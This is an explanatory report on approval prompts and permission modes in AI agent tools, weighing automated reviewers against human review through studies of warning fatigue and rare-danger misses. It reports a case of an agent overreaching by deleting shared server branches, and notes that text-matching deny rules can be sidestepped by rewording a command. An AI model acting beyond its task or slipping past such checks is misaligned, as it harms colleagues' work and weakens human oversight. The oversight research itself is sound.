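# Human approval prompts in AI agent tools: do users choose the safer option, and what do defaults do?

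## What does an agent's approval prompt ask, and what would the safer answer be?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. Because a tool call can delete files, send messages or spend money, many agent products can show an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse an action before it runs. Many also have a permission mode, a setting that determines which actions run without asking. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have both, and so do some assistants that handle email and files for people who don't program. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, states that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, but each product can choose how it asks.

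An approval prompt protects users only if they reject the dangerous actions it shows them. Whether they do, and whether they choose a safer mode when they have the choice, are empirical questions. Answering them requires looking carefully at what a prompt shows the user and defining "safer" so that refusing every action does not automatically count as safest.

### One action, from proposal to prompt

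Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which draws on the company's internal log of agent errors, describes a case in which a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a named line of work in git, a widely used system for keeping versions of code. Some branches exist only on the programmer's own machine, while others sit on a shared server where colleagues may depend on them. The agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern it had built. The user may have meant only the local ones. This is overreach, an action that goes beyond the task the agent was given. Overreach can happen without an attacker or ill will, and in this case the agent was trying to do what the user wanted.

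The model cannot delete anything directly. It produces a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool (the command line) and the input for it (say, `git push origin --delete` followed by the branch names). An ordinary program around the model receives this text and decides what to do with it. For Claude Code, Anthropic documents six checks in a fixed order:

1. The program runs any hooks, which are scripts that the user or an employer has installed and which can refuse the call.
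2. It looks for a deny rule, which blocks the call.
3. It looks for an ask rule, which sends the call to a person.
4. It applies the session's permission mode.
5. It looks for an allow rule, which lets the call run.
6. If nothing has settled the matter, it asks for a decision. In an interactive session that means an approval prompt.

Because of this order, a broad deny rule overrides even a narrow allow rule. The program applies the rules, so telling the model to leave the shared branches alone affects what the model tries but doesn't add a rule to the program's list.

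According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's approval prompt shows the command, a brief description and the question "Do you want to proceed?" It can offer four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this kind; yes, and switch to automated review; and no. For a shell command, the second answer saves a rule that allows similar commands in every later session in the same repository. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* says that the code editor VS Code makes "Allow Once" the default button for terminal commands and puts broader approvals in a dropdown.

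The literal question concerns one command. To answer it well, the programmer has to work out what the command will do (this form of `git push` removes branches from the server, not from the laptop) and whether that falls within the original request. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. They found that both considerations shaped practitioners' decisions, as did their familiarity with the agent and the environment it was running in. Working out what a command will do is even harder for people without a software background. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, notes that tools' technical names often do not reveal consequences such as spending, publishing or deleting.

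A plain "no" stops only this command. The agent may then propose deleting the same branches some other way, so Salerno and colleagues want tools to separate refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. Claude Code lets the user attach a comment to a refusal. The best answer to this prompt would probably be a refusal with the comment "Only the local ones", since it prevents the harm and lets the task continue.

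### The answer and the mode

The user chooses both how to answer the prompt on the screen and which permission mode to use. The mode determines how many prompts appear. The two choices are easy to confuse because a prompt about one command can also offer a change of mode or a permanent rule. A user who carelessly answers "yes" allows one action they could at least have read, but a careless "don't ask again" also allows actions that nobody has seen yet.

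In manual mode, the program asks before each action that can change something. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists reads as the only actions that run without asking in this mode. The program would therefore show a prompt and wait before deleting the branch. Automation researchers call this management by consent, as opposed to management by exception, where the machine acts unless a person steps in. Under its `on-request` policy, OpenAI's Codex instead works inside a sandbox, a walled-off area of the machine, and asks only when an action would cross the boundary.

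Standing rules are set in advance to allow, refuse or require a prompt for a whole class of actions, and they apply in addition to any mode. A rule that refuses every command beginning with `git push` would block the deletion before anyone saw a prompt, but it would also block ordinary uploads of finished work. Such rules match the text of a command, so the same push written as `git -C . push` would not be blocked. Anthropic warns users not to treat these rules as a security boundary.

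Automated review replaces the person with a second model. In Claude Code, this reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's own explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. According to Anthropic, it should block the branch deletion because the request was vague and the action was destructive and irreversible. The agent then receives the reason and tries another approach. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. VS Code instead prompts the user whenever the reviewing model does not approve a call. Claude Code now starts most interactive sessions in automated review, a change that Anthropic began with *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

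In bypass mode, Claude Code runs the deletion without a prompt or a check, with a few exceptions, including actions covered by explicit deny or ask rules and recognised attempts to erase the user's home directory. Anthropic tells users to use this mode only in isolated environments where the agent cannot damage the host machine.

| Mode | Claude Code | Codex | VS Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual mode | Manual | Default permissions | Manual permissions |
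| Automated review | Auto | Auto-review | Assisted permissions |
| Bypass mode | Bypass permissions | Full Access | Allow all |

### What products offer besides constant prompts

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares the permission systems that researchers have proposed with the ones that people use. Michael and Roesner started from recent and influential papers on agent security, followed the citations until early June 2026, and collected 30 candidates. They dropped nine that dealt with models lacking tools, fixed a single policy for all users, or described no concrete system. For each of the remaining 21, they recorded how a user states what the agent may do, how the system turns this into an internal policy, and how it enforces the policy while the agent runs.

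Three aims recurred across the 21 proposals: little effort for the user, formally grounded rules, and enforcement by predictable code instead of an AI model's judgment. None achieved all three, though some came close. Only three proposals relied on asking the user to judge actions during the task.

Michael and Roesner then examined five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (a desktop agent), ChatGPT in chat mode, ChatGPT in agent mode, and Codex. They set up each one in a clean environment and, where the product allowed it, gave it access to a test Gmail account or a local folder. They asked it to do tasks such as drafting and sending an email, repeated the tasks under every available setting, and finally revoked the access to check that it had ended.

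The researchers found mostly one extreme or the other. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and users could not turn this off or agree in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and freely opened Gmail. The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval", but with "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking. The browser's log showed the call tagged as needing no approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. Users could prevent it only by cutting off the tool. Codex did better, with a visible switch for automated review that was off by default, although once turned on it covered every tool in the session.

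They attribute the pattern to commercial products lacking the middle ground that the research proposals explore. When a product stops asking the user, an AI reviewer usually takes over. The user often has little or no control over that reviewer, so someone tired of prompts has no other option.

I would be a little careful with this as a description of every user's position.

Programmers can partly avoid this problem because Claude Code, Codex and VS Code all accept standing rules, but those rules can be too broad. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizable minority of internal users at OpenAI had rules allowing any command beginning with `python`, which permits nearly anything. Michael and Roesner's walkthrough covered only two companies' products over a few weeks, and they had to infer how the closed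 software worked from its behaviour. It shows what the products offered in mid-2026 but not how people used them.

### When is one option safer than another?

Refusing the branch deletion is safer than allowing it. But refusing every prompt fails as a policy, because it blocks all the useful actions along with the harmful ones, and the user might as well not run the agent.

Judging an option therefore requires measuring both the share of harmful actions it stops and the share of needed actions that still get done. Refusing everything stops all the harmful actions but also all the needed ones, while approving everything lets them all through. In Yan's experiment, participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of them overreach. Yan recorded how much overreach each permission design blocked and how many of the required actions went through, along with the number of prompts and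 the time they took.

An option is clearly safer if it stops more harm and completes at least as much of the needed work. If it does better on one measure but worse on the other, whether it is safer depends on what could be lost. Many needless interruptions are justified to protect a colleague's only copy of a month's work, but almost none to protect a scratch file.

By the same test, manual mode is not automatically safer than other modes. It stops a harmful action only if the action triggers a prompt and the user refuses it. If a user sees prompts for ten harmful commands and refuses three, a reviewing model that blocks eight of the ten is safer for that user. Manual mode is still safer for a user who would refuse all ten.

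Anthropic's own test gives a rough estimate of the break-even point. Its automated reviewer let through 17% of 52 real cases of overreach, so a person would have to catch more than 83% of them to do better. With so few cases, a true miss rate anywhere between about 9% and 30% would fit the result. The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, because it came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Anthropic likewise says that automated review is a large improvement on bypass mode, but arguably worse for someone who checks every action carefully.

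### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

Reviewers, whether people or models, can usually let fewer harmful actions through if they accept blocking more harmless ones, and vice versa. The fast first stage of Claude Code's reviewer, instructed to block when in doubt, missed 6.6% of the real overreach cases and blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding a slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first one flagged, cut the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of overreach cases missed to 17%.

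How often a reviewer's refusals are justified depends partly on the base rate, the share of all prompts that concern a harmful action. Consider a reviewer who misses 20% of harmful actions and wrongly refuses 2% of harmless ones. If 10 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, a base rate of 1%, the reviewer catches 8 harmful actions, misses 2, and refuses about 20 harmless ones, so fewer than a third of the refusals are justified. At a base rate of 39%, or 7 overreach actions in 18, about 96% of the refusals are justified with the same error rates. Refusing is then far more rewarding even though the reviewer is no more skilled, so results from an experiment with frequent overreach may not carry over to work in which it is rare.

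A low base rate also makes approval rates hard to interpret. If 1% of prompts are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 990 out of 1,000, and someone who approves without reading approves all 1,000. Researchers can tell the two apart only in a test where they know which prompts were harmful.

It is uncertain how often agents attempt harmful actions, but Trębacz and colleagues give illustrative figures from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted a user in manual mode, and the automated reviewer refused 7 of them. If those refusals were all correct and the reviewer missed nothing, about 1% of the prompts would have concerned a harmful action. If Codex had asked about every action instead, the share would have been about one prompt in 1,400. However, the reviewer sometimes refuses harmless actions and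 approves harmful ones, and the ratios vary with the task and how the sandbox is set up.

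## Do people read confirmation dialogs and heed warnings?

Software asked people to confirm actions long before AI agents existed, and researchers have measured how people respond, in some cases across millions of users. People mostly don't read these dialogs, but they don't approve everything either. Large majorities obey some warnings, and Chrome users turn down most websites that ask to send them notifications. How people respond to an agent's approval prompt depends a lot on which of these dialogs it resembles.

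### Accepting out of habit

In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a consent dialog in one of twelve versions, which varied three features. Users were less likely to consent when the dialog asked politely or when the button labels presented the decision as voluntary, although earlier findings in social psychology suggested that a polite request would win more agreement. The more the dialog resembled the licence agreements that people have to accept before installing a program, the more blindly users accepted it.

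Böhme and Köpsell think this happened because licence agreements have trained people to accept anything that looks like one. They also think politeness has a small positive effect, but that a larger number of quick, rule-of-thumb answers hides it. They used response times and visits to the online help to separate quick answers from considered ones. The experiment doesn't show that anyone consented wrongly, since accepting may have suited most users. But it is hard to see why the dialog's appearance would matter so much if users were deciding based on its content.

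User Account Control, which Microsoft introduced with Windows Vista, resembles an agent prompt more closely because it interrupts the user before a specific action. When a program tries to change the system itself, for instance by turning off the firewall, Windows switches to a protected screen that malicious programs can't imitate and asks for approval. An administrator only has to click, while someone with a standard account must enter an administrator's credentials.

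In *User Account Control*, Fathi (2008), then a Microsoft vice president, reported that among customers who shared their usage data, home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after its first service pack. These rates alone are weak evidence that users ignored the prompts, because most prompts probably concerned harmless actions that the users had started. More worryingly, in one Microsoft lab study only 13% of participants could give specific reasons why a prompt had appeared, and some didn't remember seeing one. Participants who couldn't explain or remember a prompt are unlikely to have judged whether the action was safe.

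Vista's prompts also became rarer without users becoming choosier. In the first months, half of all sessions (roughly, the time between logging on and logging off) included at least one prompt. Software makers then rewrote many programs that had demanded administrator rights unnecessarily. By August 2008, the number of distinct programs and tasks causing prompts had fallen from 775,312 to 168,149, and the share of sessions with a prompt had fallen to a third. Many needless prompts were gone, yet users approved a slightly larger share of those that remained. A prompt in every third session is still a lot, though, and Fathi worried that people were answering out of habit. Some expert users had turned the feature off, even though Vista made the setting hard to find.

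Most home users could approve these prompts with a click, without entering a password. According to Fathi, 75% of machines had a single account with full administrator rights, excluding machines in companies and in families with parental controls. Many owners may not have chosen this, since Windows made the first account on a machine an administrator account.

### Noticing a request and understanding it

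Android used to ask for all of an app's permissions at once. After pressing "Download", the user saw a final page listing what the app would be able to do, such as read contacts or send text messages, and could either accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, tested whether this page informed users. They surveyed 308 Android users recruited through advertisements inside apps, and watched another 25 people install apps on their own phones. They told the 25 only that the study was about choosing and using apps, to avoid prompting them to think about security.

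In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed something. In the lab, 4 of 24 participants (17%) looked. Ten others knew that the page listed permissions but ignored them, and three of these said without being asked that they used to look and had stopped. The remaining ten did not know about the list, although they had just gone through the page that showed it. The lab sample is small, so the true share who look could be anywhere from 5% to 37%, but the survey sampled different people and the result was nearly the same.

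Those who did look often misunderstood what they saw. Felt and colleagues gave each survey respondent three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allows, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. An answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, though about half of the answers contained at least one correct option. Many mistakes seem to have come from the large headings above each permission. For a permission under the heading "Services that cost you money", nearly as many people thought an app could charge their credit card as realised it could make phone calls. In the lab, participants examined an app they already used and said whether it could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing.

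People's reports of their own caution were also unreliable. In the survey, 57% said they had abandoned an installation because of permissions, but only 5 of the 25 lab participants could describe doing so, and two of those five barely understood what permissions meant. Only two lab participants paid attention to permissions, understood them reasonably well and had ever acted on them.

Felt and colleagues suggest that a careful minority might be enough to protect other users, because experts can post warnings in an app's reviews, which 22 of the 25 lab participants consulted. An agent's user can't rely on strangers' warnings in the same way, because the agent composes each command for the task at hand. In 2015, Android began asking for sensitive permissions while the app is running, so these numbers describe a design that Google has largely replaced.

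### Warnings that most people obeyed

Browser warnings work better than their reputation suggests. *You've Been Warned* (Egelman, Cranor and Hong, 2008) studied warnings about phishing, in which a fake website imitates a trusted one to collect passwords. The researchers recruited 60 people for what they described as a study of online shopping. Participants bought cheap items from Amazon and eBay with their own credit cards, then checked their email to confirm the orders. Along with the genuine emails, the researchers sent a fake one saying the order would be cancelled unless the participant followed a link. Nearly everyone who received a fake message followed its link.

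All 20 people who used Firefox 2 turned back when its warning blocked the page. Internet Explorer 7 had a similar full-page warning, but 9 of the 20 people in that group still entered their details. Another 10 people saw a milder Internet Explorer warning, a small box they could only dismiss, and 9 of them entered their details. So did 9 of 10 people who saw no warning. The small box could take five seconds to appear, and anyone already typing dismissed it by accident.

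The Firefox users obeyed the warning, although only 13 of the 20 read it in full. Nineteen understood their options. Two Internet Explorer users never read the warning and still escaped harm. They closed the window, clicked the link again and got the same warning, repeating this four or five times before deciding that the website was broken. Egelman and colleagues call this failing safely, meaning that a person who pays no attention ends up with the safe result.

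About a third of those who turned back did so even though they believed it would cancel their order. Most of those who carried on said they didn't trust the warning, and several said they had seen it before and knew to ignore it. Internet Explorer used a similar page for less serious problems, which probably explains why half of its users thought they recognised the phishing warning, compared with a fifth of Firefox users. People were tested on the browser they already used, so the groups weren't randomly assigned, but the gap between 0 of 20 and 9 of 20 is large.

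The less serious problems usually involved certificates. A browser checks a site's certificate to make sure that it has reached the real site. The check can fail because the site is an impostor or because the owner let the certificate expire or set it up wrongly, and the browser usually can't tell which. In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) asked 409 people what they would do on seeing such a warning, and fewer than half said they would continue. Then they watched 100 people look up information online. On a bank's website, 90% continued past the warnings in Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7, and 55% past the one in Firefox 3.

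The lab setting may explain some of this. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more representative sample, over 40% of participants said that the setting had influenced them, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task. Akhawe and Felt, who describe both experiments in *Alice in Warningland* (2013), therefore measured what people did on their own computers. They counted the outcomes of 25.4 million real warnings, mostly in May and June 2013, using data that Firefox and Chrome users had agreed to share. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked past.

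| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users turned back at five of these six warnings, which is strong evidence against the view that people always click through. However, Akhawe and Felt had only about 11,000 certificate warnings from Firefox, all from people testing pre-release versions, compared with 16.7 million from Chrome. People who agree to share usage data may also differ from everyone else. Akhawe and Felt suspect they are more likely to click through dialogs, in which case the general public would be more cautious than the table suggests.

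### The odd one out

Akhawe and Felt doubt that extra clicks explain why Firefox users bypassed certificate warnings less often than Chrome users, although Firefox required three clicks and Chrome only one. For malware and phishing warnings, Chrome required two clicks and Firefox one, yet Chrome users still clicked through more often. Of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks on the certificate warning, 84% also made the third. People seem to decide once whether to proceed, then click as often as they have to.

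Part of the gap between the Chrome and Firefox click-through rates comes from differences in which warnings were counted. Chrome didn't let users past certificate warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, so its rate left out cases where they would probably have been careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox also remembered an exception by default, while Chrome asked again on every visit. If someone turns back from one faulty site and clicks through to another nine times, Firefox would record one click-through in two warnings, or 50%, and Chrome nine in ten, or 90%, for the same behaviour. Comparisons of approval rates between agent tools have the same problem, because a tool that saves a rule after "don't ask again" stops counting the approvals that follow.

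Repetition may have changed behaviour too. Chrome users clicked past 82% of warnings about an untrusted certificate issuer, the most common kind, but only 57% of those about expired certificates. About half of the untrusted-issuer warnings ended in a click-through within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as a sign of warning fatigue. Expired certificates could also surprise people because the site worked before. Either way, at least some users noticed which problem they had. Users pressed Chrome's "Help me understand" button on only 1.6% of certificate warnings.

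Technically skilled people weren't reliably more cautious. In Firefox, Linux users clicked past 34.8% of phishing warnings and Windows users past 8.9%, but for Chrome's malware warning, Linux users had the lower rate. Akhawe and Felt treat Linux use as a rough sign of expertise, though they did not verify this. Egelman and colleagues found that more experienced Internet Explorer users tended to ignore that browser's warning more often. Experts may be better at telling when a warning is false, or they may just be more confident. This matters for coding agents because their users are mostly programmers.

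Google later redesigned the certificate warning, and more people began to turn back.

### Requests that people turn down

Chrome users refuse or ignore most website requests for permission to send notifications. In 2020, Google introduced a quieter version of the prompt that interrupts users less.

So people can see a request constantly and still not approve it. This is probably because visitors can read an article whether or not the site is allowed to send notifications, and refusing or ignoring the request is the quickest way back to the page. With User Account Control, the quickest way back to work was to say yes. In both cases, people could respond without reading the prompt. I therefore don't think the low grant rate is evidence of careful judgement, since a person who dismisses every request will also dismiss the few that would have been useful.

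### What the obeyed warnings have in common

What users lose by refusing can't be the whole explanation, because a phishing warning also blocks the page they wanted, and most of them still gave up on it. Whether people believe the warning also seems to matter, and they have more reason to believe some warnings than others. Both browsers based their malware and phishing warnings on Google's list of dangerous sites, whose false-positive rate Akhawe and Felt considered negligible. Certificate warnings were wrong far more often. Akhawe and Felt cite an earlier estimate that a fifth of the thousand most popular sites with secure connections triggered false ones, so clicking past a certificate warning may often have been the right decision.

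The effect of a warning's frequency is harder to separate from that of its accuracy. Dividing Akhawe and Felt's warning counts by the number of Chrome installations that showed each type gives about 3.7 certificate warnings, 2.8 malware warnings and 1.9 phishing warnings per installation over five weeks. The click-through rates come in the same order, but with only three data points and a large difference in accuracy, this is weak evidence that frequency itself matters. Nobody in these studies varied how often a warning appeared while holding its accuracy fixed. Only Böhme and Köpsell ran a large experiment with different versions of the same dialog, and they varied its presentation.

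The safe option also has to be obvious. Both full-page phishing warnings told users to leave and gave them a way to do it. Internet Explorer's small box gave no recommendation or choice, and some people who read it knew it was related to security but didn't know what to do. On Android's permission page, the only way out was to give up the app.

### Where agent prompts fall

An agent's approval prompt stops the action until someone answers, so users can't miss it the way people missed Internet Explorer's small box. Ignoring it is also safe in the narrow sense that an unapproved command doesn't run. But the agent may then sit idle, which makes ignoring the prompt much less attractive than ignoring a notification request. The user wants the task finished, and answering "yes" is usually the fastest way to do that.

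Agent approval prompts look worse than browser warnings on frequency and accuracy. On OpenAI's figures for Codex, a user in manual mode would see about seven prompts in a task of 100 actions. Chrome users who ran into certificate warnings in 2013 saw about four over five weeks. If OpenAI's automated reviewer judged correctly, about 99% of the agent's prompts would concern harmless actions. These aren't strictly false alarms, because a manual approval prompt isn't a warning that something is wrong, but users still learn from them, as they would from false alarms, that the answer is nearly always yes.

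Only some products give users a safe way to continue. Claude Code's option to refuse with a comment is better than anything Android's permission page offered, because the user can redirect the agent and continue the task. But this takes more effort than choosing "yes", and the user has to know what to ask for instead. Programmers, at least, may find a shell command in an agent prompt easier to judge than a certificate error. Someone who uses an agent to manage email is probably more like the Android users who confused phone calls with credit card charges.

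Prompts in manual mode are therefore much more like User Account Control prompts than phishing warnings. A tool can make its prompts more like phishing warnings by asking only when something looks wrong, as VS Code does when its reviewing model does not approve an action. The reliability of those prompts depends on the reviewer's accuracy. If 1% of actions were harmful and the reviewer had the error rates that Anthropic measured for its own two-stage system, it would flag about 12 of every 1,000 actions, and 8 of those would be harmful. A prompt that is right two times in three is still less reliable than a phishing warning, but it gives users far more reason to stop and look than one that is right one time in a hundred.

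## Why do people approve without looking?

Researchers have offered at least four explanations for careless approval. Attention fades when the same dialog keeps appearing. People overlook dangers that are rare. Someone who has just decided to do something tends to confirm the decision without checking the details. Reading every prompt may also take more time than it saves. All four could apply to the same user at once, but they imply different remedies, so it matters how much each contributes.

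### Attention fades with repetition

Habituation is a fall in attention to a signal that someone sees repeatedly, and it can happen without a conscious decision. On the standard account, people form a mental model of a signal the first time they see it, unconsciously compare later signals with that model, and respond less when the two match. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, then kept falling.

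To test whether attention to security warnings recovers after a rest, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eyes on five consecutive days. Each day, participants saw 20 warnings four times each in the same form, and another 20 in four versions, which had an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. They also saw pictures of ordinary software, some of them new each day, so that the researchers could distinguish habituation from tiredness. Participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight, and the brain scans showed no significant recovery on the last day. Participants habituated more slowly to the warnings that changed.

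People who look less at a warning may still obey it, because they recognise it and know what to do. The same team tested this for three weeks with 102 students, who used their own Android phones. Each weekday, the students downloaded and ranked three apps from a store that the researchers had built but pretended not to run. A warning before each download listed what the app would be able to do. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as permission to delete their photos, and had quizzed them to check that they knew all four. The warning always looked the same for 55 students, although the permissions in it varied, while its appearance kept changing for the other 47.

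At first, both groups of students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those who saw the unchanging warning rejected 55%, and those who saw the changing one rejected 76%.

That is a steep decline for people who saw fewer than five warnings a day, or about 71 over the three weeks. By OpenAI's figures, a Codex user in manual mode would see that many approval prompts in roughly 1,000 actions. The warning whose design never changed also looked a lot like an agent's approval prompt, with a familiar frame and different contents each time.

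Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so perhaps they still noticed the warnings but learned to disbelieve them. Vance and colleagues reply that nothing bad happened to the students whose warnings changed in appearance either, yet they stayed fairly careful. This is good evidence that appearance matters, but disbelief may still have played a part, since that group's caution also fell by 11 percentage points. The rarity of risky requests can't explain the decline, because more than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission.

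There is also some evidence that how often people see a dialog matters by itself, which the browser studies could not establish. In an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2014), as Vance and colleagues summarise it, showing a dialog more often cut to a third the share of people who immediately noticed a change in its message.

If habituation is the main reason people approve agents' actions without looking, refusals should become less frequent during a session and partly recover overnight, and users should stay alert longer when the prompt's appearance changes. Refusals do fall over long agent sessions, but boredom or growing trust in the agent would produce the same decline.

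### Rare dangers are easy to miss

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) studied searches in which there is usually nothing to find, such as checking luggage for knives or mammograms for tumours. Participants looked for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent objects. When the researchers cut the share of displays containing a tool from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a later paper on cancer screening. The miss rate counts only displays that contain a tool, so having fewer tools to find doesn't raise it by itself. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect.

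It also occurs with malicious emails, which are closer to an agent's prompts because the person has to judge what a text means. In a simulated clerical job, participants handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks, depending on the group. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Participants in that group saw only about three attacks each, so the results are weak evidence about any one person, but the pattern across the groups was clear.

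Harmful agent actions may be even rarer than that. The closest evidence comes from a mobile game in which players screen luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In the research article, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by roughly the same number of percentage points.

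These frequencies are for single kinds of item, and players came across illegal items overall more often. That might make the game a better comparison for agents, because users may also see some kinds of harmful action less often than others. A programmer who has refused several file deletions may never have seen an agent publish a private document, and would then be looking for deletions instead.

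*Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes one leading account of why people miss rare targets, in which searchers who seldom find anything stop looking sooner and inspect less of each display. Motor habit may also contribute. After pressing "nothing there" many times in a row, people can press it again before they have finished looking. Searchers could catch such mistakes when experimenters let them correct their last answer.

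A newer explanation is that people's minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses this explained most of the increase in misses when targets were rare. The researchers still think rarity has some direct effect, partly because the statistical models that left it out usually outperformed the others by only a small margin. The questions may have pulled people's attention back to the task, in which case the experiment understates how much minds normally wander.

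If users miss dangerous prompts because those prompts are rare, rather than because of habituation, a new colour or layout probably wouldn't help much. In the search experiments, people missed rare targets even though the arrangement of objects changed from one display to the next. Users should, however, catch a larger share of the dangerous prompts when 5 out of 20 are dangerous than when only one is.

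The comparison with X-ray screening is limited because a knife may be hard to see in a cluttered X-ray, while an agent's prompt usually shows the whole command. Users who approve a dangerous command have often seen it but not recognised the danger.

### Confirming what one already meant to do

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman distinguishes two kinds of error. In a slip, as he defined it in *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983), the person's intention is right but the result doesn't match it. In a mistake, the intention or the plan is itself wrong. Norman argues in *The Design of Everyday Things* (revised edition, 2013) that confirmation dialogs work much better against slips than against mistakes.

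In one of Norman's examples, a writer tries to type a capital W but presses the wrong modifier key, which triggers the command to close the window. A confirmation dialog appears. The writer wasn't expecting one, notices the error at once and cancels. In another example, the writer wants to close a window of temporary notes, but a different window is active. The same dialog appears, and this time he expects it, so he accepts without reading and loses his work. Norman counts this second case as a combination of a slip (closing the wrong window) and a mistake (accepting the dialog unread). The dialog failed because the writer was thinking about the action (closing a window) and not its object (which window).

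An agent's user is in a slightly different position, because the agent chose the command and it is more likely to surprise them. If a coding agent suddenly proposes to send an email, the user will probably stop and look, as the writer did when the first dialog appeared. But in Anthropic's branch-deletion case, the action matches the request, and the only problem is that the branches are on the shared server.

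If Norman is right, users will catch actions that look out of place but overlook overreach that resembles what they asked for. This is worrying because an agent trying to do what the user wants will tend to overreach in that way. However, Norman argues from everyday examples, not an experiment, so there is less evidence for this explanation than for habituation or rarity.

### When not reading makes sense

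Careless approval may also be a reasonable way to save time. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, made this argument about security advice in general. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim loses 10 hours, which averages six minutes per user. Advice that took more than about one second a day to follow would take more time than it saved, even if it worked perfectly.

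Herley's rule is that a security precaution is worthwhile only if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents, and he found that real advice often fails this test. He estimated that phishing cost Americans $60 million a year, or 33 cents per online adult, which is less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage of the time. He found no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved a user from harm. He argues that security experts tend to talk about the worst case, while users respond to what usually happens.

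Herley's argument shows that ignoring security advice can be rational, but not that people ignore it because they have weighed the effort against the risk. He infers their reasons from aggregate behavior, and he complains that data on successful attacks are scarce. With agents, the loss also falls on different people than in his examples. Banks generally reimbursed victims of online fraud, but nobody reimburses a programmer for a month of deleted work. Sometimes a colleague bears the loss, and the ten seconds the user saved don't make up for the harm to the team.

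Applied to approval prompts, Herley's rule compares the time users spend reading with the time they would otherwise lose to dangerous actions. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes 10 seconds to read, a user spends 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours, reading for every dangerous prompt. Even if the user catches every danger, reading is worthwhile only if the average dangerous action would cause a loss of more than 2.8 hours. It is therefore worthwhile when a typical loss is 10 hours, but not when the agent is working on files that take 20 minutes to recreate. If one prompt in 100 is dangerous, the break-even loss falls to about 17 minutes.

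But people who read prompts still miss some dangers, and rare dangers are easier to miss, which makes reading less worthwhile. Suppose the user catches only 27% of dangerous prompts, the rate at which players of the luggage game spotted the rarest items. For every dangerous prompt that would cause a 10-hour loss, the user then saves an average of 2.7 hours by reading but spends 2.8 hours reading. The game is a loose comparison, so the exact figure means little. Still, someone who knows they are bad at spotting danger has less reason to look for it.

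If users save effort in this way, they should read more carefully when the stakes are obviously high or the prompt is quick to check. Search experiments partly support this. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets carried different rewards, but a target's frequency still influenced them more than its reward. So people respond to stakes, though less than they would if they calculated carefully.

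### How much evidence should it take to refuse?

Reading a prompt rarely settles whether the command is dangerous. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, gives a rule for when to refuse. Approving has an expected cost equal to the probability that the command is dangerous, given what the user has seen, times the cost of a miss. Refusing costs the probability that it is safe times the cost of a false alarm. The user should refuse when approving has the higher expected cost. With Bayes' rule, this becomes:

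P(evidence if dangerous) / P(evidence if safe) > [P(safe) / P(dangerous)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

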